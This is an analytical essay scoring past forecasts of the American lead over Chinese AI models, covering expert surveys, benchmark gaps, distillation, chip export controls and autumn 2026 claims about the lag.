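The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three waves. The panel had 339 experts, roughly 35% of them in policy, 30% in computer science, 20% in economics and 15% in industry. The organisers also surveyed members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

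The questions in those waves covered topics such as mathematics, jobs, electricity and new drugs, but none was about which country would lead. The fourth-wave highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* were about coding, hiring, company valuations and data centres.

The third wave came closest. It asked for the average scores of the best open-weight and best closed models at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The organisers gave the panel these starting values from September 2025:

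| Benchmark | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | 2.1% (Kimi K2) | 24.8% (GPT-5) |
| FrontierMath, tier 4 (the hardest problems) | 0.0% (Kimi K2) | 8.3% (GPT-5) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.4% (Kimi K2) | 70.8% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1.3% (DeepSeek-R1) | 16% (Grok 4) |
| Average | 17.2% | 30.0% |

Every open-weight model in the table is Chinese and every closed one is American, so the starting gap was also a gap between the two countries.

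The question is to be settled using the official leaderboards and includes a rule for ties, but its wording leaves unclear how to average the scores. It mentions three benchmarks, while the starting averages use four scores, two of them from FrontierMath. Averaging those two first would make the gap 11.9 points instead of 12.8.

Saturation is a bigger problem. A gap in percentage points is small when a test is too hard for everyone, grows as the leader improves, and shrinks again as both sides approach 100%. Benaich observed that benchmarks meant to last for years were nearing their maximum scores within months. By 2030 the measured gap could be close to zero even if open models remained as many months behind as before.

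The panel's forecasts of overall progress are easier to score, and some have been too low. In the first wave, the median expert expected the best model to reach 31% on tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath by the end of 2025, up from 19% in April 2025. The best model reached 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast was about ten points too low, while a forecast of no change would have been about 22 points too low.

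In the survey's fourth wave, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the jump came from solving five of them instead of one.

These errors are weak evidence of how well the experts would forecast a lead, because a gap depends on the progress of both sides. A forecaster could underestimate American and Chinese models equally and still get the gap right, or forecast the American frontier perfectly and still be wrong about how closely China will follow.

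A separate survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, did better on FrontierMath. Its 421 forecasters gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They were mostly junior and expected very rapid progress. The survey had no question on countries or open models. It asked about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which does not show which company was ahead. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

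### Surveys that cannot be scored

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) did ask about countries, but the answers are nearly impossible to score. It surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents expected a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China, to produce most digital minds in the first decade after the first one appeared.

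To score that forecast, a judge would have to know when the first digital mind appeared, and there is no agreed test for subjective experience. Even with a test, the judge would have to decide which systems also met the survey's requirement of a capacity for welfare roughly as high as a typical human's or higher, then wait a decade and count the qualifying systems by country.

Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median respondent put the chance of any digital mind by that year at only 40%. If none exists by then, the forecast about countries won't apply.

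Even if the forecast could be scored, its sample would be a weakness. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds especially important. At least 42 of the 67 respondents were based in the United States or Britain, and only two worked in industry, so the survey was not designed to draw on detailed knowledge of Chinese developers.

Opinion polls ask about national leadership more directly. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. The poll measured beliefs about the present, so it isn't a forecast.

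### A question experts could answer

A scoreable version could be "By how many points will the best American model lead the best Chinese one on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2027?" A negative answer would mean a Chinese lead. The question would need rules for which companies count as Chinese, such as the one RAND used, and for whether unreleased models count. Because the answer is a number, nobody would have to decide whether a narrow win should be graded "partial".

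The question also needs a plan for changes to the index. LEAP's FrontierMath question has a good one. If the benchmark's problems change, the institute will pay for a test on the original version or, if that is impossible, consult at least three outside experts. An index built from many benchmarks is harder to rerun, so the organisers should save a copy of the data and method when they ask the question.

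Experts should give a range as well as a central estimate. LEAP asks for 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so about half of the outcomes should fall between an expert's 25th and 75th percentiles if the ranges are well calibrated. The organisers should also publish the current gap with the question, so that they can later compare the panel's forecasts with a forecast of no change.

If a survey needs a yes-or-no question about which model leads, the question should specify how long the lead must last. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) asks whether an open-weight model will be the single top model on "a major aggregate AI benchmark leaderboard" for at least 25% of days in 2027. The 92-day minimum excludes a brief lead after a release, and the word "aggregate" excludes leaderboards for a single skill, such as WebDev. The judge can still use other leaderboards, though the Artificial Analysis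 index is the main reference.

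## Which assumptions failed and which held

Most of these forecasts relied on an assumption about how AI progress works, which some forecasters stated and others only implied. The verdicts in the table apply to the forecasts rather than to the assumptions, because a forecast can come partly true even when the reasoning behind it fails.

| Forecast | Date | Assumption | Verdict at December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
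| Allen: controls leave China "stuck behind" in chipmaking | October 2022 | Controls take effect at once and leave few gaps | Wrong on the process |
| Anthropic: companies with the best 2025/26 models "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" | April 2023 | A lead compounds | Not yet decided |
| Sernau: open models to "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's | April 2023 | Cheap tuning can replace large training runs | Too vague to score |
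| Toner, Xiao and Ding: China "years, not months" behind | June 2023 | Developers who rely on foreign research stay far behind | Partly right |
| Schmidt: America ahead by "two or three years" | May 2024 | A shortage of chips keeps models far behind | Partly right |
| Aschenbrenner: open models' standing to change "fairly dramatically" | June 2024 | Leading companies keep their methods secret | Partly right |
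| Zuckerberg: Llama to become "the most advanced in the industry" | July 2024 | The champion of open models stays the same | Wrong |
| Schmidt: United States falling behind | November 2024 | A run of strong releases means a new leader | Wrong |
| Amodei: strong reasoning models soon beyond most companies' reach | January 2025 | The leaders' spending prices out their rivals | Wrong |
| Allen: American lead of no more than "a year or two" | March 2025 | Methods spread and costs fall fast | Right so far |
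| AI 2027: China six months behind in mid-2026 | April 2025 | A follower can make up for much of its shortage of compute | Right |
| Kessler: at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 | June 2025 | Controls cap Huawei's output | Wrong |
| Good Judgment Open: 10% chance of a Chinese organisation in first place on Arena | January 2026 | American companies keep first place | Brier score 0.01 |

### Secrecy, compute and original research

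The leading companies did not keep their methods secret for long, as R1's release soon after o1 showed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says followers can train on the leader's outputs, pick up ideas from blog posts and parties, steal them, or wait a few months and buy the same specialised training data for much less.

By 2026 there was more evidence of the scale of distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's February disclosure covered 16 million exchanges between Chinese companies and its models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. A campaign by Alibaba, reported in September, involved 151 million exchanges. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found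 that much of China's "apparent progress" depended on capabilities extracted from American models.

These figures don't show how much the copying helped. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that copying saved Chinese developers about six and a half months, but ChinaTalk notes that the estimate rests on little evidence.

American companies have since made copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, but customers who use a model to write software can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. If Chinese coding models fall further behind in 2027, Aschenbrenner's assumption will look more plausible than it does now.

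The assumption that less compute means a proportionally weaker model also failed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for the March 2025 version of V3. Grok 3 scores only 2.2 points higher, equal to about two months of progress at the recent pace. xAI is an extreme example, but the pattern also holds for Anthropic, whose Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about eight times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1 and scores 2.3 points higher.

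Compute still matters, but the American lead is shorter than the compute gap would predict. IFP put the top American companies' compute advantage at about 16 times and calculated that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The formula used earlier for the lag, 12 × ln *k* / ln *g*, gives 12.7 months with *k* = 16 and *g* = 13.8. The measured average is seven months, which by the same formula corresponds to an advantage of only 4.6 times. Chinese developers have done about as well as the formula would predict if they had 3.5 times their actual compute. Distillation probably explains part of the difference, but cheaper data, better engineering or an error in the estimate of 16 could too.

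A lack of original breakthroughs, which several forecasters treated as a sign of weakness, did not keep Chinese developers a year or more behind. They have had important ideas of their own, especially about efficiency, but American companies can adopt those too. No Chinese developer has taken the overall lead, so it is still unknown whether a follower could do so without breakthroughs.

### Controls and champions

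The export controls had large gaps from the start: legal sales of slowed-down chips, stockpiling, smuggling and, until November 2026, the rental of advanced chips abroad. The forecasts that depended on quick and nearly complete controls failed for that reason, though the controls may still affect Chinese models after a delay.

Pressure on Chinese developers has since grown. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes them as "under heavy fire" from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But the largest lag Ahmed suggests is nine months, well within the range of lags since 2023.

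The leading developers of open models also changed. In 2023 and 2024, most forecasts about open models were in effect about Meta's Llama, but by April 2026 Chinese companies led and Meta kept its best new model closed.

No Chinese company kept a clear lead over its domestic rivals either. Between December 2025 and early April 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai each released a model that scored higher on Epoch AI's index than any earlier Chinese model, and Moonshot then did so again. Three of those five gains were smaller than a point, so the order of the models could change in another edition of the index.

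Forecasts about named companies went out of date faster than forecasts about countries. For example, forecasters on Good Judgment Open were right to give a Chinese organisation little chance of first place on Arena in May 2026, but they favoured Google over Anthropic, the almost certain winner.

### What held

American developers have led overall on Epoch AI's index since 2023, and Chinese developers have stayed months behind. Yet many writers treat this short lag as evidence that the lead is about to disappear.

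In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes governments that abandon safety rules to win an AI race. Abiri objects that their policy assumes a lasting lead, even though the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. However, a leader can stay in first place for years by developing new abilities, even if each one stays exclusive for only a few months.

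A government that wants its own companies to have the best model at any given time has had that for nearly four years, but if it also wants to keep a dangerous ability out of Chinese hands, it can expect a head start of about seven months.

Grogan (2026) went further than Abiri, writing in March in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open models "have reached frontier performance". In Epoch AI's data at that time, the best open model, Kimi K2.5, had 148.2 points and GPT-5.4 Pro had 157.7. By the one-point rule, Kimi K2.5 was seven months behind. Grogan relied heavily on R1, but R1 had matched a model from 2024.

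### The no-change test

At the start of 2026, a forecaster could have used Epoch AI's average to predict that the lag would stay at about seven months. Five estimates from 2026 test that prediction. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind in April and GLM-5.2 six months behind in June. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 was 5.1 months behind in April by the one-point rule. scaling01 provisionally estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July, and Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

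The table shows how far different forecasts would have been from these readings on average, using the middle of each range.

| Forecast for 2026 | Average miss, in months |
|---|---|
| Six months, as in AI 2027 | 0.9 |
| Seven months, the average since 2023 | 1.3 |
| Four and a half months, the middle of Recorded Future's range | 1.6 |
| Eight months, the lag at the end of 2025 | 1.9 |
| One year | 5.9 |
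| No lag, as "about to overtake" implies | 6.1 |
| Two years | 17.9 |

The seven-month forecast is far more accurate than "years behind" or "about to overtake". It is no more accurate than AI 2027's six-month forecast, but with only five readings, the differences among the best four forecasts are too small to mean much.

Forecasters in 2023 and 2024 could not have used the seven-month average, because Epoch AI calculated it from data through December 2025. In April 2024 the lag was about 13 months. A forecast made then that assumed no change would have overestimated R1's lag, though by much less than Tsai's figure of two years. Individual lags have ranged from four to 14 months, so the lag at a given time can differ from even a good average by seven months.

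The test also favours short forecasts slightly, because it mostly measures the lag at new Chinese releases, when the lag has just fallen.

Public release dates may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's article adds about two months to the usual estimate because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. This adjustment matters little for the test, because all the readings use release dates, but it matters for judging what the companies can build.

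The lag's past stability is not evidence that it will stay stable. The no-change forecast will fail if AI systems start doing most AI research or if China's chip shortage begins to limit its best models.

### Which forecasts people remember

After Kimi K3 came out, the German broadcaster DW wrote that China had gone from "up to five years behind" to just a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye". No measured lag since 2023 has been longer than 14 months, which means that much of the change was in what people believed about Chinese models.

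Some estimates of the United States' lead over China were close to correct. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said in June 2026 that the lead was six to nine months. CAISI estimated that the best Chinese model that month was six months behind. In July, Axios reported that American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, under a headline that China had "just erased" the lead. Kimi K3 was then four to five months behind on the estimated ECI, so the estimates were only a little too long and the headline was wrong.

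An example with invented numbers shows how much selective quotation can distort a forecasting record. Suppose 80 people forecast little change and 60 are right, while 20 forecast something dramatic and four are right. Overall, 64% are right. Later writers quote half of the dramatic forecasts and one in 20 of the others, without regard to who was right. On average, they quote ten dramatic forecasts, two of them right, and four of the others, three of them right. The success rate among the quoted forecasts is about 36%.

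The rate falls further if writers also prefer embarrassing failures. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, the 2025 LessWrong post, for example, openly looked for people who had underestimated China, so Tzezana's accurate estimate of six months to a year would have been of little use to it.

The opening table has the same weakness. Several of its forecasts are well known because the people who made them ran companies or held office, and others because they failed badly. The share of its forecasts judged wrong is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI forecasters are wrong. This matters less for the tests of the assumptions, because one clear counterexample refutes a claim that something can't happen.

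People also choose striking evidence when they make new forecasts. Qian's example is the departure of prominent researchers from the United States to Chinese companies, which many observers treat as a sign that America is losing its talent. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

### Whether interests explain the errors

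Some errors did suit the people who made them. Kessler's department ran the export controls, and he put Huawei's output at a quarter of its true level. Huang wanted to sell chips to China and said China was only "nanoseconds behind". Zuckerberg overrated his own company's models, and Amodei overrated how hard it would be for other companies to compete with the leaders. If each error were equally likely to help or hurt the speaker, all four would help about one time in 16.

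That calculation greatly overstates the support for the theory, because anyone who knows how a forecast turned out can usually find an interest that fits the error. A chip seller can use the claim that China is close behind to argue that the controls have failed, and a laboratory can use it to argue for tighter ones. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer said American laboratories were "clearly worried", since they would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open-weight models. Mozilla makes open-source software, so his interests could explain his view too.

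Many accurate forecasts also came from people and organizations with a stake in policy. Amodei wanted tighter controls when he put V3 seven to ten months behind, a range that includes the later average. Patel and colleagues were campaigning for limits on memory when they correctly forecast Huawei's output for 2025. CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip rules, and its result for V4 Pro agrees with Epoch AI's.

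Some forecasters seem to have argued against their own interests. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also reported that Tang Jie of Zhipu AI had warned that the gap might be widening, just after his company raised money on the stock market. But executives at the conference blamed limited computing capacity and export controls, and an executive who wants more chips has a reason to emphasize the harm from the shortage.

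Forecasters with no obvious stake made similar mistakes. RAND's crowd had an incentive to be accurate because the platform scored its members, but it gave a Chinese model only a 30% chance of reaching Arena's top three. Schmidt overestimated the American lead in May 2024 and underestimated it in November, though his interests are unlikely to have reversed in six months. Lack of information about Chinese developers explains these errors at least as well as self-interest does.

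Abiri and Grogan both say that certain beliefs persist because they serve someone's interests. Abiri argues that technology companies want freedom from regulation and politicians want simple stories. Grogan argues that forecasts of enormous training costs helped AI companies justify their valuations. Both may be right about the motives, but a forecast can be correct even if it benefits its author.

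The sample is too small to settle the question. A proper test would need many more forecasts, and someone would have to record each forecaster's interest without knowing the result. Until then, a forecaster's interest is a good reason to look for an independent measurement rather than assume the opposite of the forecast is true.

### One episode or a track record

All this evidence comes from a few years of one technology, so it may amount to a single episode rather than a track record. The forecasts are not independent tests, because they concern the same few companies and often depend on the same events. R1 alone counted against Tsai's forecast, Schmidt's May estimate, the Foreign Affairs article and the RAND crowd's forecast, so these four failures are closer to one failure than to four.

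The period since 2023 is also too short to rule out a substantial risk of the US losing its lead in any given year. If a Chinese model had had a 25% chance of taking the overall lead each year, the chance of four years without a change would still have been 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

The rule that followers stay within months of the leader does not hold in chipmaking, which is the closest comparison to AI development and the industry AI depends on most. China's manufacturing process was about five years behind TSMC's in 2023 and about eight years behind in 2026. Knowledge of how to train a model spreads through papers, former employees and the model's own answers, but building an EUV machine requires thousands of specialised suppliers as well as knowledge.

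The objection is a good reason not to assume that the gap will always be seven months. It does much less to weaken the finding that several assumptions failed, because a single episode can show that something is possible. Chinese developers had far less compute and depended heavily on other people's research, yet they came within months of the frontier. Anyone who still argues that a follower in that position must be years behind needs to explain why the next case would be different.

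## Testing the claims about leads made in autumn 2026

Two claims from autumn 2026 about the American lead over China are hard to reconcile. On 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company Bloomberg, put the lead at a record low of 3%. On 27 November Ahmed wrote in Tom's Hardware that Chinese models "might fall even further behind Western counterparts, by up to nine months". Ahmed also gave current scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, a gap of about 28%.

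The second percentage for the American lead is nine times the first, though they are less than two months apart. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests and models rather than from growth in the lead.

| Question | Bloomberg Intelligence, 5 October | Tom's Hardware, 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| Which yardstick? | LiveBench | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for the current gap; none for the nine months |
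| Which models? | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Which date? | September 2026 | Late November 2026 for the scores; none for the nine months |
| Public or private tests? | Public benchmark, designed to replace its questions regularly | 60% of the weight on private questions or hidden answers |
| Months or points? | Points, given as a percentage | Points for the present, months for the future |
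| Who gains from it? | Chinese developers and opponents of chip controls | Supporters of the controls, and American developers who want to stop distillation |
| What would prove it wrong? | Different LiveBench scores | Almost nothing, because of "might" and "up to" |

### Bloomberg Intelligence's 3%

Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the American model in Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison, led LiveBench with 83.4 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came sixth with 81.1, according to ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026). The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of the higher score, which suggests near parity. But DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 of the 100 available points, 14% more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's lost.

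The lead on LiveBench had been shrinking during 2026. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, concluded that V4.1 Flash delivered "comparable performance" to the leading American systems, The Straits Times reported.

Other tests of the same model don't support that conclusion. In late October an updated V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. By Bloomberg Intelligence's method, that is a gap of 45%. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, scored 36. In the week of Bloomberg Intelligence's report, DeepSeek had no model in the top 30 on Arena's text board, where the Chinese models came from Moonshot, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai.

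The 3% figure is therefore very likely accurate for LiveBench in September, but it is weak evidence of the overall gap between the two countries. V4.1 Flash was the best Chinese model on LiveBench but not on the other benchmarks, and LiveBench seems to suit it unusually well.

Lea also argued that China's progress "casts further doubt on the long-term sustainability of US technological supremacy in AI". This claim has no date or measure, so it is too vague to score. His only dated claim was that the Chinese AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. He warned that rankings shift, and Mint added that a smaller gap did not mean Chinese companies would overtake American ones.

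*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, repeated the 3% figure but left out that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. It did quote Chinese experts on weaknesses in reasoning, chips and original research. It also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and was now two to three months behind. Two to three years is longer than any lag measured since 2023, and two to three months is shorter than any on Epoch AI's index.

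### Kimi K3 two months after its release

Kimi K3's fall in rank on the index that Ahmed used shows why the date of a reading matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the model third, with 57 points, on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced it. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, The Korea Times reported.

The lag in months had grown as well. K3 was provisionally four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index in July. It was still the best Chinese model there at the end of August, so the passage of time alone must have increased the lag to about six or seven months.

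Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap in the month DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, when a Chinese model compares most favourably. Ahmed compared a Chinese model from October with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released less than three weeks earlier. The timing of each comparison favoured the conclusion drawn from it, so a fair comparison would average the gap over several months.

### How a 3-point gap became 18 points

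Ahmed's scores are accurate, but they can't be compared with scores from earlier in the year, because Artificial Analysis kept changing its index. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 points and Kimi K2.6 54. In July, both had 44. Similarly, the drop from K3's 57 points in July to K3.1 Pro's 47 in November isn't evidence that Moonshot's models got worse.

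Artificial Analysis made its largest change of the year in late October, when it launched version 5. On the previous version, the best open-weight model had been three points behind the leader, according to IT之家. On the new one it was 12 points behind, with K3.1 Pro at 46 and Opus 5.5 at 58. A month later the gap was 18 points, with Fable 5.2 at 65 and K3.1 Pro at 47. Of the 15-point increase, nine points came from the new tests and six were added over the following month, mainly because of new American models.

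Private questions and hidden answers now carry 60% of the weight. IT之家 concluded that developers had inflated their scores by preparing for public questions, and that version 5 removed this inflation. That is probably part of the explanation, since Chinese models have often done worse on private tests.

Private tests can't explain the whole gap. One of the widest differences was on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, where Opus 5.5 scored 68% and K3.1 Pro 37%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists that test as public. It counts for 10% of the index, so the 31-point difference accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points between the two models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, K3.1 Pro scored highest of all models, at 67%. The new version of the index measures harder and different work, and Chinese models are much weaker at some of it than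 at the rest.

Another problem with the 28% figure is that 15% of the index comes from a chess-style rating whose zero is as arbitrary as that of Arena's scores. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and then divides by 2,000. The 18-point figure is better to quote, as long as the index version is given with it.

Version 5 is probably a better guide than LiveBench to how models handle long, difficult tasks. It supports the claim that American models had a large lead on such tasks in late November. But most of the apparent widening since early October came from the switch to new tests, so the widening is poor evidence that China had fallen behind during the autumn.

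### Where the nine months came from

Ahmed's figure of nine months started from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, not from the scores of 65 and 47. Epoch AI's average of four months for early 2026 falls within that range. Ahmed then suggested that the gap would grow to "an estimated nine months" if limits on distillation slowed Chinese developers further, but did not say who had made the estimate or how.

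The article also cited an Epoch AI comparison as showing that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Opus 5.5 in intelligence. But that comparison, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cybersecurity, so the figure doesn't belong among the 2026 estimates of the overall gap. Excluding it raises the average error of the no-change forecast of seven months from 1.3 months across five estimates to 1.5 across four.

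Ahmed added that newer models such as Fable 5.2 had probably widened this gap. They may well have widened it in points, but the lag in months is the time since American models reached GLM-5.3's level. A new American model doesn't change that date, so the lag grows only as time passes without a better Chinese model.

The strongest evidence for a growing lag comes from a Reuters report on delays, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Two unnamed people said that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One of them partly blamed safeguards against distillation, and said that new limits on rented chips could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another unnamed person said that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expected a gap of 12 months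 or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. Kimi K4 might then not appear until about the middle of 2027.

The missed date reportedly has already passed, though the report relies on anonymous sources. The later dates are predictions, and Moonshot's depends on a complete loss of access that had not occurred. Moonshot was already looking for chips to rent in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs.

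A developer can also take longer to release a flagship without its country falling further behind. Moonshot's six-month interval counts only K2, K2.5 and K3, leaving out K2.6, released in April, and K3.1 Pro, released in October. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November while GLM-5.5 was late. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has enough developers for others to keep it near the frontier if one or two stumble. According to Gul, the delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, which would put it beyond the reach of rules on rented Nvidia chips. However, LongCat's popularity doesn't show that it was near the frontier.

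The new rule on rented chips could still matter a great deal. It requires licences for computing arrangements outside the United States that exceed the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s. A training run as large as the one for DeepSeek V3, a 2024 model, would take about five months on that many chips. The rule can't have affected any of the models whose scores Ahmed compared, because it took effect on 19 November and operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences.

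The evidence on distillation is more mixed. Anthropic said copiers extracted 10 to 100 times less hidden reasoning after it introduced new safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Ahmed, citing The Information, wrote that DeepSeek was struggling with such obstacles. But The Information had reported in October that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. They had apparently turned to OpenAI because of Anthropic's defences. By late November, according to Reuters' source, Moonshot had moved on to models from Google and Meta.

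No one has published server logs or training data that would confirm these accounts, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance. If the accounts are right, K3.1 Pro benefited from copying Astra and was still 12 points behind on version 5. The crackdown may slow the next generation of Chinese models, but it is a poor explanation for the gap in November.

### The nine-month claim as a forecast

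As Ahmed worded it, the claim can hardly fail. A lag of four months would be consistent with "up to nine months", and so would a lag of eight. A version that could turn out wrong is:

*On 30 June 2027, the best publicly available Chinese model will be at least nine months behind the American frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index.*

The judge would use the edition of the index current on that day, count both open and closed models, apply RAND's definition of a Chinese organisation and treat scores within one point as equal. On 30 September 2026, nine months before the deadline, the best American models were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The forecast would therefore come true unless a Chinese model had come within a point of the better of those two by the deadline.

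Later American releases can't change the answer, as is also true of Sentinel's fixed threshold of 160. Both sides' scores also come from the same edition, so revisions cause less trouble. If Epoch AI stopped publishing its index, the judge could use the Progress Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, which estimates general ability across the firm's changing tests and puts models released since November 2022 on one scale.

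The June deadline gives the curbs time to have an effect, since existing rental arrangements can continue until February. If Chinese developers stayed at their average lag of seven months, one of them would match Astra in about April 2027, almost three months before the deadline, and the forecast would fail. A three-month delay would make it come true, and Reuters' sources expect GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4, the two models most likely to match Astra, to be late.

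Lags above nine months have been uncommon. The clearest case on Epoch AI's index lasted from December 2023 to May 2024, when no Chinese model had matched GPT-4. Based on that history alone, the probability would be little more than 10%. The delays and the new rule are good reasons to raise it, and about one in three seems reasonable. This estimate is a judgement, and it should fall if Z.ai releases a strong GLM-5.5 early in 2027.
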